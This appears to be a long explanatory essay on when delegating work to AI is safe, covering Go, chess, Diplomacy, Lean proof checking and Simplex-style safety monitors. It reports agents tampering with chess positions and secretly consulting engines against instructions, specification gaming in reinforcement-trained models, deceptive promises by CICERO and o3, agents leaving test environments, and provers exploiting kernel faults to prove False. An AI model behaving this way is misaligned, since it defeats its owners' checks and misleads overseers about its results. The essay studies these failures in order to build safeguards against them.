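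Nobody came to harm in any of these games. KataGo lost hundreds of games to an opponent that amateurs can beat, but its owner could have said before the first attack that losing a game was the worst it could do. The closed list of possible outcomes made the program's failures harmless without making it reliable.

They were harmless partly because little depended on the result. The rules of Go limit how a game can end, but not what people stake on it. If someone had bet a house on KataGo, the possible results would have been the same, but a loss would have been ruinous.

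### Chess with access to a computer

KataGo's failures also affected nothing outside the game because it could only place stones or pass. An AI agent that plays chess on a computer may be able to do much more, including changing the files that record the game.

In early 2025, Alexander Bondarenko, Denis Volk, Dmitrii Volkov and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies the offensive capabilities of AI systems, tested what agents would do with such access. They told seven language models to win against Stockfish, a chess engine much stronger than any human or any of the models, and ran hundreds of trials with each model. As TIME reported, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to interfere with the game in 37 per cent of its trials and succeeded in 6 per cent. DeepSeek R1 tried in 11 per cent and never succeeded. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only after the researchers hinted at it, and OpenAI's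 o1 and o3-mini did not try.

In one trial, o1-preview was losing and wrote that its task was "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then altered the position in its own favour, and Stockfish resigned. A record of results would list this game as a win, one of the three possible outcomes in chess. Those outcomes don't include a separate entry for a win obtained by changing the board, so anyone who looked only at the results would be misled.

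Simon's requirement to describe the illegal moves as well as the legal ones is easy to meet for KataGo, because its illegal moves are all placements of stones. For an agent playing chess with access to a computer, the illegal moves include everything the computer allows it to do, and their consequences may have nothing to do with chess.

### Whether it was cheating

In *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, López reports that Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, objected to the word "cheating". He thought it was "anthropomorphizing wildly" to give a model a task and then accuse it of cheating when it used the means available. Other critics pointed out that changing a saved chess game is often legitimate. A programmer might do it to check that an engine resigns at the right time. The models had wide access to the computer, were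 encouraged to look around, and were told to win against an opponent they could not beat, so the task could reasonably have been read as a puzzle about computers.

A researcher on the study accepted that the experiment was somewhat ambiguous, but thought the behaviour was closer to cheating than to fair play. Chess has well-known rules, the models have learned them, and most of the models did not interfere with the game unless prompted to. A critic replied that the rules of chess are the same everywhere, so a model cannot use them to determine whether a particular task is a game of chess or a puzzle that contains one.

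It is also unclear why the other models did not interfere. Some may have been unable to. The Decoder reported that in preliminary runs, weaker models such as Llama 3.3 could not even come up with a coherent chess strategy. Inability is a less plausible explanation for o1, which was more powerful than o1-preview. Volkov suggested that OpenAI might have tightened its safeguards between the two, but nobody outside the company could tell whether it had changed the models' behaviour in general or only in set-ups like this one. Ladish added that developers often change models without telling users, so the same test might give different results later.

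Whether the models were dishonest or misunderstood the task matters little to someone deciding whether to delegate. Either way, an owner who assumed that the agent would only make chess moves would have been wrong in more than a third of o1-preview's trials. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy, because clearer instructions should solve the problem if the models misunderstood the task.

A later experiment gave considerable support to the critics. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated another researcher's chess test, in which agents could secretly ask a chess engine for moves. The original instructions said the test would measure the agents' ability to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms", which no language model can do by its own play. Phan and colleagues changed only this sentence, to refer to "chess ability with other players". Over twenty games with each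 wording, GPT-6 Astra's use of the engine fell from 90 to 15 per cent of games, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30 per cent to zero. Most of the behaviour therefore depended on how the researchers had described the task, although Astra still consulted the engine in three games with the new wording.

### When an honest win is possible

Phan and colleagues also designed board-game tests in which each agent started from a favourable position, in one of thirty chess puzzles or twenty Go positions, and could restart up to six times. The instructions described a tournament to evaluate the agent's playing ability. They encouraged the agent to look around the game's files before its first move and did not explicitly forbid help from an engine. The researchers counted trying to get an engine's help or to change the game as cheating, but not looking at files.

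Across chess and Go combined, the share of games in which an agent cheated by this definition ranged from zero to 100 per cent, though every agent faced the same closed list of possible outcomes. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 2 per cent of games, GPT-6 Astra in 25 per cent, GPT-6 Sol in 82 per cent, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 93 per cent and Grok 4.7 in 100 per cent.

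López had written that there would be a problem of alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) if models broke the rules after researchers told them to follow them. Phan and colleagues ran a similar test on four of the agents in chess, adding the sentence "Solve the problem yourself and submit your own work." With this reminder, Astra and Fable never cheated, but Muse Spark 1.3, a model from Meta, cheated in 27 per cent of games and Gemini in 73 per cent. When the reminder was "Don't cheat!" instead, Gemini cheated in 87 per cent. Misunderstanding can't fully explain why an agent seeks outside help after being told to do its own work.

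The software that connects a model to its tools also affected how often it cheated. Muse Spark cheated in 50 per cent of board games when it ran on Meta's own software and in 94 per cent when it ran on a general-purpose alternative. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, cheated less on the general-purpose software, with its rate falling from 31 to 14 per cent. So a good result for a model in one set-up may not hold after its owner connects it to different tools.

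Good behaviour in games was also a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated at board games but cheated every time in a writing test where it could look for another candidate's story. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall cheating rate, at 11 per cent, but in 62 per cent of its attempts at mathematical research it opened a solution it was not supposed to use. Phan and colleagues warned that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planted. Those opportunities were artificial, so the percentages don't estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary use.

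Ladish had suggested that models behave this way because rewarding them for solving difficult problems trains them to be "relentless". *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) reports evidence for this in a broader set of tasks. Specification gaming means doing something unintended that scores well on the stated test of success. In one of the paper's eight settings, a sales agent could reach its quota by recording an invalid sale. In another, a customer-service agent could raise its average rating by not sending the rating form to angry customers.

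Researchers compared four pairs of models, one from before and one from after reinforcement learning, in which a model practises problems and is rewarded for success. In all four pairs, the model with this training gamed the test more often, with relative increases of 32 to 170 per cent. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because some of the models without this training struggled to get far enough in the harder tasks to exploit them. Giving a model a way to withdraw from an impossible task, or telling it not to exploit a particular weakness, substantially reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

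An owner who wants an agent to play only chess can put it in KataGo's situation by allowing it to do nothing except make legal moves. This depends on software that the agent cannot alter or get around, as the $200 limit on rebooking flights did. Such barriers can fail. In 2026, as Phan and colleagues noted, AI companies disclosed that agents had left their test environments and attacked outside systems. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would do more than it was permitted to do. Without the safeguards used in its public release, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time, whereas GPT-6 Astra never did. But Astra cheated in a quarter of the CheatBench board games, so its perfect score on OpenAI's test is weak evidence of how it would behave in a different kind of task.

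### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, players have a fixed set of moves but can say whatever they like. Seven players each command one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, write their orders in secret and then reveal them all at once. A player wins by controlling 18 of the 34 supply centres, or the surviving players can agree to a draw. Promises are not binding, and breaking them is an accepted part of the game.

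The possible results of Diplomacy can therefore all be listed, as in chess, but players can write anything in their messages. People read these messages and act on them, whereas software deleted the texts about the lamp before anyone saw them. A message can also affect its reader in ways that never appear on the board.

Meta reported in *Science* in 2022 that its program CICERO could play Diplomacy at a high human level. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the average of the human players and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game. One part of CICERO predicted what the other players would do and chose CICERO's moves. A language model then wrote messages to the other players that fitted those plans, and filters removed messages that were nonsensical or unwise to send.

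Meta's researchers tried to make CICERO largely honest by training its language model to write messages that matched the moves it intended at the time. CICERO could still change its plans later and break a promise. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) argued in *AI Deception* that it also planned deception in advance. In one of their examples, CICERO was playing France and agreed with Germany to move against England. It then offered to support England, and told Germany once England trusted it. A later change of mind does not easily explain this offer, because CICERO made it after agreeing to move against England.

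Defenders of CICERO can answer that people who play Diplomacy expect lies. This is a good answer for false promises about fleets and armies, which at worst make another player lose the game. It doesn't cover another example from Park and colleagues, in which a technical fault kept CICERO silent for ten minutes and it then told a human player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. The rules of Diplomacy allow players to mislead each other about their orders, but whether a player is a person or a program is a fact outside the game.

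General-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy without a specially built planner. In 2025, Alex Duffy of the media company Every ran games between such models, and OpenAI's o3 was the most successful. In one game, o3 persuaded Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to join its side by offering a four-way draw, then later betrayed Claude and won. Duffy's version of the game had a short, fixed list of possible results that did not include a four-way draw, but o3 still promised one and Claude believed it.

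## Computer-checked proofs and verified programs

Claude had to trust o3's promise, but a mathematician doesn't have to trust an AI system that supplies a proof, because software called a proof assistant can check every step. OpenAI and Anthropic both use a proof assistant named Lean.

To use Lean, someone first writes a statement in its formal language, along with any definitions it needs. For example, the statement might be that the sum of two even numbers is even, where a number is even if it equals 2*k* for some whole number *k*. A person or an AI system then supplies a proof. If the two numbers are 2*k* and 2*m*, their sum is 2(*k* + *m*), so *k* + *m* is the whole number that the definition requires. The author can write this proof as a few short commands, which other parts of Lean expand into a complete argument. A small program called the kernel checks that argument against fixed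 logical rules and accepts or rejects it. It would reject a proof that gave the sum as 2(*k* + *m* + 1).

Lean treats every statement as a type, a category of object such as "whole number" or "list", and treats a proof of that statement as an object of that type. The kernel therefore only has to check that each object has the right type.

The kernel therefore permits what Tomašev and colleagues called trustless delegation. If the kernel works correctly, any statement it accepts follows from Lean's axioms (the assumptions Lean starts from), even if the prover was guessing or trying to deceive. A bad prover can still waste money, but its owner can limit how much. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models 68 open problems from the work of the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős and let each model spend up to $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 per cent of them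 and the other models solved none. The spending limit meant that no model could waste more than $20,400, and the failed attempts added no false theorems to mathematics.

### Keeping the prover away from the verdict

An agent that can edit a chess board can also edit a copy of Lean. Lean may run arbitrary code while it processes a file, so an agent with full access to the computer could change the result of the check, the statement being proved or the library of definitions.

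Adamczewski and Bloom let their agents alter anything in a sealed software environment with no network connection, and took out only the text of the finished proof. A program called Comparator, from the organisation that develops Lean, then checked that text in a separate environment against a trusted copy of the statement. It accepts a proof only if the statement and all the definitions behind it are identical to the trusted ones. Without this check, an agent could redefine "even" to mean "whole number" and have almost nothing left to prove. Comparator also rejects proofs that use any axiom beyond Lean's standard three, because an agent could otherwise add its conclusion as an axiom. Finally, it rechecks the whole proof with the kernel.

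Adamczewski and Bloom still had to trust the kernel, Comparator and the barrier around it. They did not have to trust the agent.

### Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis

By September 2026, large formal proofs had become almost routine. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, noted that Anthropic had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean and "hardly caused a stir". The same week, OpenAI resolved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Quanta Magazine reported that 10,000 OpenAI agents had found that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", and that Lean had checked the result.

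In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns a problem called 3-SAT, which asks whether a set of on-off switches can be arranged to satisfy many conditions at once, where each condition mentions only three of the switches. With *n* switches there are 2ⁿ settings to try. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that no algorithm can do fundamentally better. More exactly, there is some fixed δ above zero such that no algorithm can solve every case in fewer than 2^(δ*n*) steps. The new algorithms need at most

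2^O(*n* × log log *n* / √log *n*)

steps, where O allows for a constant factor. The fraction log log *n* / √log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below δ*n* however small δ is. It shrinks very slowly, though. With logarithms to base 2, it is about 0.66 when *n* is 2¹⁰⁰ and still 0.13 when *n* is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model found its algorithm on 16 October with no human input, and that OpenAI's model found one the same day. By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers had assumed ETH or a stronger hypothesis. OpenAI's first written version was "completely unreadable", and a team spent ten days rewriting it. The kernel's check doesn't depend on whether people can follow the argument, so mathematicians can have good reason to accept a result before they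 understand it. Understanding may come later. A month after the announcements, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) described a simpler refutation.

The kernel does not check what people might do with a theorem. This one has little use outside theory. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every setting unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. But the kernel would also have accepted the proof if the algorithm had been fast enough to break widely used codes. Having a fixed test for whether a proof is correct therefore doesn't let us list everything that could happen once the result is public.

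### Proving the wrong statement

The kernel also doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the intended one. OpenAI's Lean theorem has (log log *n*)² where its paper has log log *n*, so the theorem proves a slightly slower running time than the paper gives. The fraction still shrinks to zero, and the theorem still refutes the hypothesis, but a person had to read the statement to establish this, as Szeider did. Anthropic acknowledges in the documentation for its own proof that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says".

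The papers and the formal proofs also measured running time differently. Novaknown explains that both Lean proofs counted steps on a theoretical machine, while the papers gave times for a model of an ordinary computer. In November, Carlos Toledo, working independently of both companies, reported checks that closed this gap, though some of the connecting steps were in prose. Toledo added that whether Lean's definition of the hypothesis matches the textbook one "remains a reading, not a theorem".

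These differences turned out not to matter, but a similar one did in November 2025. Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, had produced a Lean proof for problem 124 on Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked other Lean users whether this was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard answered that someone who knew the problem first had to confirm that the formal statement was right. Bloom then explained that the proof was correct but that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. Aristotle had solved the easier one, which came from two fairly obscure collections of problems and which Bloom compared to a competition question. The solution appeared to contribute nothing to the harder version in the original paper. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have miswritten the question in the collections.

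Google DeepMind found the same difficulty on a larger scale. In December 2025, it ran an AI agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. Aletheia did not use Lean, and an AI verifier checked its arguments in ordinary language. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that 212 answers passed this check, and that mathematicians could give a definite grade to 200 of them. They found fundamental errors in 137. The other 63 were technically correct, but only 13 addressed the question Erdős had intended.

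Lean would have caught errors like those in the 137 flawed answers, since it accepts no invalid steps. It would not have helped with the 50 that correctly answered the wrong question, because if someone had formalised the problems with the same misreadings, Lean would have accepted valid proofs of them. Most of the misreadings came from notation and definitions, because Aletheia had not received the website's conventions and some technical terms have several legitimate meanings. In other cases, Erdős or the website had left out a condition, which made the problem too easy.

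One such omission, in Erdős problem 75, misled experts for a time. The problem is about graphs, which are sets of points with links between some of them. Colouring a graph means giving each point a colour so that no two linked points match. A stronger version of the problem asks for a graph that needs ℵ₁ colours (ℵ₁ is the smallest infinity too large to count through), although every finite part of it contains a large share of points with no links between them. Another of Google DeepMind's models found such a graph, and the proof worked after mathematicians repaired an invalid step by adding an assumption. However, the problem should also have required the graph to have only ℵ₁ points, and the model's graph has more. Bloom's website had accurately copied the problem from a 1995 paper by Erdős, which already contained the mistake. Feng and colleagues learned of it only after consulting outside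 experts.

A single ambiguous word can leave a question open. Adamczewski and Bloom mention problem 741, where "density" has three possible readings. An AI agent disproved the statement under one reading and proved it under another, but it remains unsolved under the third.

People still have to read the statement, but this is usually much less work than reading the proof. When Adamczewski and Bloom prepared their test, 18 of the conjectures had no Lean version, so they used software to write one for each, and Bloom reviewed the results. He needed expert knowledge of the problems to do this, but he didn't need to be able to solve them. The reader must also check the definitions, since the file may define a familiar word in an unfamiliar way.

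### Faults in the kernel

The kernel is also a program and can contain mistakes. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a complete Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with help from AI. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's file revealed a fault in the kernel rather than disproving the conjecture.

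Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False, Lean's name for a statement that should have no proof. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a proof of False can be used to prove any other statement.

In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian excerpts the developers' explanation of the fault. A file can define a new type by nesting it inside another, as when each branch of a tree holds a list of smaller trees. For such a type, the kernel generates an extra definition. If the outer type had a parameter that it never used, the parameter disappeared from the extra definition before the kernel checked it. Someone could therefore supply an expression of the wrong type for that parameter and derive False from it. Lean's ordinary input checks would have caught the expression, but Kumar's file bypassed them and sent the definition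 directly to the kernel. The developers had a fix ready one hour after Gopinathan's report.

Comparator offered no protection, according to the release notes for Lean (2026), because it relies on the same kernel. A separately written kernel can help, but only where its mistakes differ from those of Lean's kernel. Lean (2026) lists several such kernels, including nanoda, written in the programming language Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean itself, and points out that disagreement between kernels exposes bugs. Nanoda did not have the fault in Lean's kernel, but a week-old version accepted Kumar's file because of an unrelated fault, which its developer had just repaired. The file used the position that Lean's kernel ignored to hold an expression that the old nanoda would accept. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.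 Lean4lean shared the original fault because its developers had copied that part of its design from the official kernel.

People found more faults that summer, often using AI. Patrick Hulin had used GPT-5.6 Sol to find one that did not affect Comparator and was repaired on 22 July (Lean, 2026). Release notes from 21 August describe several others (Lean, 2026). In one, the kernel stored and combined its earlier findings that two expressions were equal, so the result of a check could depend on which checks came before it. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported this fault after using the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent used it to produce two different proofs of False. Nanoda rejected both but accepted a bogus proof based on another fault, which the developers believed lean4lean did not have.

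A fault outside the kernel can also produce a misleading display. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, shows a tiny, meaningless proof of the theorem with Lean's marks of approval beside it. The fault was in a function that cuts up text, and the company's researchers came across it while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

By March 2026, a search for such faults had found seven proofs of False in Rocq, another proof assistant, and none in Lean's official kernel. This was weak evidence that Lean's kernel had no such faults. A more capable prover is more likely to find any fault that remains, and if its only goal is to have proofs accepted, that goal does not favor a real proof over one that exploits the fault.

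Lean's developers repaired all of these faults, and none of them invalidates the results described earlier. The bogus proofs needed input built to exploit a particular mistake, and the refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis appeared two months after the August repairs. Repairs also last longer in Lean than they did in Go. KataGo remained vulnerable to other kinds of ring after training against one, whereas adding a missing check to Lean's kernel removes that mistake for every future proof. Anyone who doubts an old proof can recheck it with the repaired kernel and several independent ones.

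### A verified program and the software around it

Lean can also prove that a program behaves as intended. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a new version of the compression software zlib, and proved its main parts correct. One of the theorems covers every possible input smaller than a gigabyte:

decompress(compress(*data*)) = *data*.

Testing could not establish this, because there are far too many inputs to try. People still need to read the theorem carefully, since a program that left its input unchanged when compressing and decompressing would satisfy it without making anything smaller.

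*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (from the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!) describes an attempt to break lean-zip. The blog's author removed the proofs and documentation so that an AI agent would not know the code was verified, then told it to look for bugs. The agent, a version of Claude, ran 16 programs in parallel for about 19 hours, and these fed lean-zip unusual and damaged files 105,823,818 times. The agent also wrote 48 files by hand, based on known attacks against older compression software.

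It found no memory faults in the verified code. Such faults let a program read or write outside the memory set aside for it, and attackers often exploit them. The result was impressive because compression software written in older languages has had such faults for decades.

But the agent did find a memory fault in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses while it runs. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24, and it kept this total as a 64-bit number, which returns to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. A damaged file of only 156 bytes could cause a request for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. The total then wrapped round to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes for far more data. The proofs about lean-zip rested on the assumption that the runtime was correct.

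The agent also crashed the program through its archive parser, which no proof covered. The parser relies on the size that a ZIP file records for its contents, so when a tiny file recorded several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), the parser tried to reserve that much memory. The ordinary unzip program first checks the recorded size against the file's real size.

The proofs therefore worked where the agents had applied them, and the failures came from code that the proofs either assumed to be correct or didn't cover. A company that lets AI agents write verified software would need to know which parts of it have been proved correct. Faults in unproved code can also affect the kernel, since it too can run on Lean's runtime. One of the August repairs fixed a counter in the runtime that could overflow on a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. An attacker could have used the overflow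 to make the official kernel accept a proof of False. Nanoda was unaffected because it doesn't use Lean's runtime.

### Proofs about the physical world

Some researchers want similar guarantees for AI systems that act on the physical world. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) set out a plan for this at ARIA, a British research funding agency. AI would help people build a "gatekeeper", which would let another AI system act only within agreed limits. Dalrymple suggested electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials as early uses.

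The plan belongs to a group of approaches that its supporters named Guaranteed Safe AI in 2024. These combine a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system meets the specification. Since nobody can usually rule out every accident, the proof may instead limit their probability. If *I* is the set of plausible starting conditions, Dalrymple wanted to show that

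P(unsafe result | *C*) ≤ *p* for every *C* in *I*,

where *p* is a probability of harm that people are willing to accept. Ordinary safety tests try a finite number of questions and give little confidence about the rest, as KataGo's owner could confirm. A proof would cover every case in the model, including ones that nobody had thought to test.

This approach does not require anyone to list the outcomes. Dalrymple wanted models that could have infinitely many states and include continuous quantities such as temperature. But the models would have to include every way in which using the system could cause harm. If a model omits one, the system can be dangerous even though the proof is valid. Dalrymple expected AI to help write the models and teams of people to audit them.

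Critics doubt that anyone can build such models for the most serious threats. To prove that a DNA synthesis machine would never produce a dangerous virus, a manufacturer would need to predict what any genetic sequence might do inside a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Measuring the starting conditions would be another enormous task. Even with a correct proof, a buyer would have to confirm that the actual machine matched the design in the proof, with no manufacturing faults or hidden parts.

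They also point to what engineers verify today. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal methods to check part of its landing system against every permitted input. The check ruled out certain design errors, but it did not cover the Martian wind, a defective transistor or the landing as a whole.

Supporters reply that engineers don't have to verify every possible machine, because they can design ones that are easy to verify. Physicists know the laws that govern ordinary matter, and engineers have well-tested models of fluids, materials and circuits. Supporters also expected AI to become very good at proving theorems, and the results of 2026 confirmed this. That removes one obstacle, but the critics had already accepted that AI would help with proofs. Their main objection was to the models and measurements, and a Lean proof about 3-SAT is not evidence about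 either.

There is more agreement about narrower guarantees. A programmer can prove, for example, that software will never command two motors to turn in opposite directions at once. The proof covers only the commands, so someone must still test whether the motors carry them out. Engineers can also prove things about the machine's behavior if they have a good model of it, as they do for some industrial and flight controllers.

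## Controllers with a proven safe region

A controller reads a machine's sensors and adjusts the machine, often many times a second, so nobody could approve each adjustment in time. The speeds, positions and temperatures it deals with can usually take any value within a range, so nobody could list all the machine's possible states. For some machines, engineers can still find a safe region and use it to prove that the machine will never reach a harmful state.

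A safe region is a set of states with two properties. None of the states is harmful, and from each of them the controller has some action that keeps the machine inside the set, whatever its surroundings do within stated limits. Let *x* be the current state, *u* an action, *w* a disturbance such as a gust of wind, and *f* the function that gives the next state. The second property is then that

for every *x* in *S* there is a *u* such that *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*) is in *S* for every permitted *w*.

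A machine that starts in *S* can stay there indefinitely. Avoiding harmful states one at a time is not enough. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, gave the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car is undamaged until it goes over the edge, but it leaves the safe region earlier, when it can no longer stop in time.

### Braking in time

Suppose a car is travelling at speed *v* towards a stationary obstacle at distance *d*, and its brakes slow it at a rate *b*. It needs *v*²/2*b* to stop, so its safe region is

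*d* ≥ *v*²/2*b*.

While the car brakes, its stopping distance falls by one metre for every metre it travels. A car that satisfies the inequality when it starts braking therefore satisfies it until it stops.

The car needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s if its brakes slow it at 5 m/s². A monitor that checks the distance every 0.1 s must intervene at 42 m, because the car covers 2 m between checks. If it let the car continue from 41 m, the next check would come at 39 m, which is too late. This assumes the car doesn't speed up between checks. If it could accelerate at 3 m/s², the monitor would have to intervene at about 43.2 m.

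The inequality covers infinitely many combinations of speed and distance without anyone having to list them, which refutes the claim that delegation is safe only if the outcomes can be listed. Delegation is safe here because of the proof that the car cannot hit the obstacle. A defender of the rule could reply that the outcomes can be listed as "hits the obstacle" and "does not hit it", but as with the floodgate, that complete list wouldn't make delegation safe without the proof. The proof also covers only collisions with the obstacle, and a car that brakes hard may still be hit from behind.

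On ice, the same brakes might slow the car at only 2 m/s². It would then need 100 m to stop, and if the monitor intervened at 42 m, the car would hit the obstacle at about 15 m/s. The algebra in the proof is still correct, but its assumption about braking no longer holds. Engineers could design for ice and have the monitor always intervene at 102 m, but the car would then brake far too early on dry roads. Otherwise the car needs some way to detect that conditions have changed.

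### An untrusted controller with a simple backup

The monitor in this example can leave the driving to another controller. The proof holds however badly that controller drives, because the monitor takes over while the car can still stop. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, in a 2001 paper on "using simplicity to control complexity". *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which controller is in charge. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, described Simplex as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

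Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates the principle with two programs for sorting a list. One is slow but verified, and the other is fast, but nobody has managed to verify it. The fast program is allowed to rearrange the items but not to add, remove or change any, and a simple check then tests whether they are in order. If they aren't, or if the program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead.

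This is much like checking a proof with Lean. With a physical machine, though, we may be unable to tell whether a particular command is correct. Sha argued that such a command is still safe to carry out if it leaves the machine in a state the backup can handle. Simplex therefore doesn't require a list of outcomes or a full specification of success.

Sha's real example was the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is complex and was new to that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses rules from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle. The untrusted part can also be a person, such as a patient who presses a button for more morphine after surgery. The pump has to be safe however often they press it.

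Such a design works only if engineers verify that faults in the untrusted controller cannot corrupt the backup or the software that switches to it. The backup must also run on time and work despite every fault the engineers have planned for. If an AI agent could edit the monitor's files, as o1-preview edited the chess position, the design would fail the first condition.

### Shields for controllers that learn

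A controller that learns by trial and error may try dangerous actions. To prevent this, Alshiekh and colleagues added a "shield", a monitor that blocks any action that could take the machine out of its safe region.

One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The controller has to learn when to open the inlet valve so that the heater uses as little energy as possible, but nobody knows in advance how energy use depends on the water level. The designers do know that 0 to 1 litre flows out each second, and that 1 to 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The tank must never overflow or run dry.

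Alshiekh and colleagues find the safe region by modelling the problem as a game. An opponent chooses the flows within those limits, and the controller chooses whether to open or close the valve. The safe region is the set of positions from which the controller can avoid ever losing, whatever the opponent does. The game has 602 states, although the real water level can take infinitely many values. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at the highest rate with no outflow would fill the tank to 100.

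A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace any unsafe action the learner chooses. With the second method, the shield must stay in place after training, because the learner may never learn to avoid mistakes that the shield always corrects. Under either method, the shield blocks an action only if that action could lead to failure in the model of the tank.

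The game counts any event the model rules out, such as the tank losing 3 litres a second through a leak, as a win for the controller. The tank could then run dry even though the shield worked as designed.

For complicated machines, an exact solution of this kind takes too much computation, so researchers also train neural networks to mark out a safe region. Such a network, called a "neural certificate", may put the boundary in the wrong place. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) points out that a shield based on an unverified certificate is not guaranteed to be correct, and proposes checking the certificate while the system runs.

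Some certificates are small enough to check beforehand. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest for verification software that included certificates for nine control tasks. The software had to prove, for every state within wide limits, that the marked region contained no harmful states and that the machine would never leave it. But each task's state could be described with two to six numbers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes complete verification of realistic learned systems as not yet achievable, and recommends a Simplex monitor to supplement testing and partial proofs.

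### Errors in the sensors

The monitor measures distance and speed through sensors, which can be wrong. If engineers know how large the errors can be, they can allow for them. Suppose the car's sensors may overstate the distance by up to 3 m and understate the speed by up to 0.5 m/s. When they show 20 m/s, the car may be doing 20.5 m/s. It would then need 42 m to stop and would cover about 2 m before the next check. Allowing for the 3 m distance error as well, the monitor should intervene at a measured distance of 47.1 m.

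Such a margin does not help if the sensors miss the obstacle, because the monitor then has no distance to check. A second copy of the same vision software would probably miss it too. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore applies the Simplex idea to perception, and favours backups that use different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. It also lets the learned and safe parts exchange more information than they did in earlier designs such as Neural Simplex, which passed limited information from the backup to the learned controller to reduce unnecessary handovers.

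Other controllers can also make a proof inapplicable. If two cars drive towards each other at 20 m/s each, and each has a monitor that treats whatever is ahead as stationary, both will brake when they are 42 m apart, but they need a combined 80 m to stop. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes guaranteeing safety as substantially harder when several controllers act independently, because engineers then have to reason about the interactions as well as each decision.

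### Avoiding collisions in the air

ACAS Xu helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. It gives one of five pieces of advice, which are to carry on or to make a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The distances, angles and speeds it must respond to can combine in infinitely many ways. An early design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns because certified aircraft computers have limited memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to imitate the table, and these needed less than 3 megabytes.

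*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to prove facts about these networks for every input in a range. Each network has 300 units that output the larger of zero and the number they receive. If someone knew which units were at zero, the rest of the problem would be linear equations and inequalities, which computers solve easily. But there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of units at zero. The method searches for an input that violates the desired property, and if no such input exists, the property holds. To avoid checking every combination, it leaves most units undecided until it has to consider their two cases separately.

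Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. It took them more than five hours to prove one of these, that a network would advise a strong right turn if another aircraft was near and approaching from the left. For another property, they found an input on which the network disagreed with the table. Five of their checks ran out of time.

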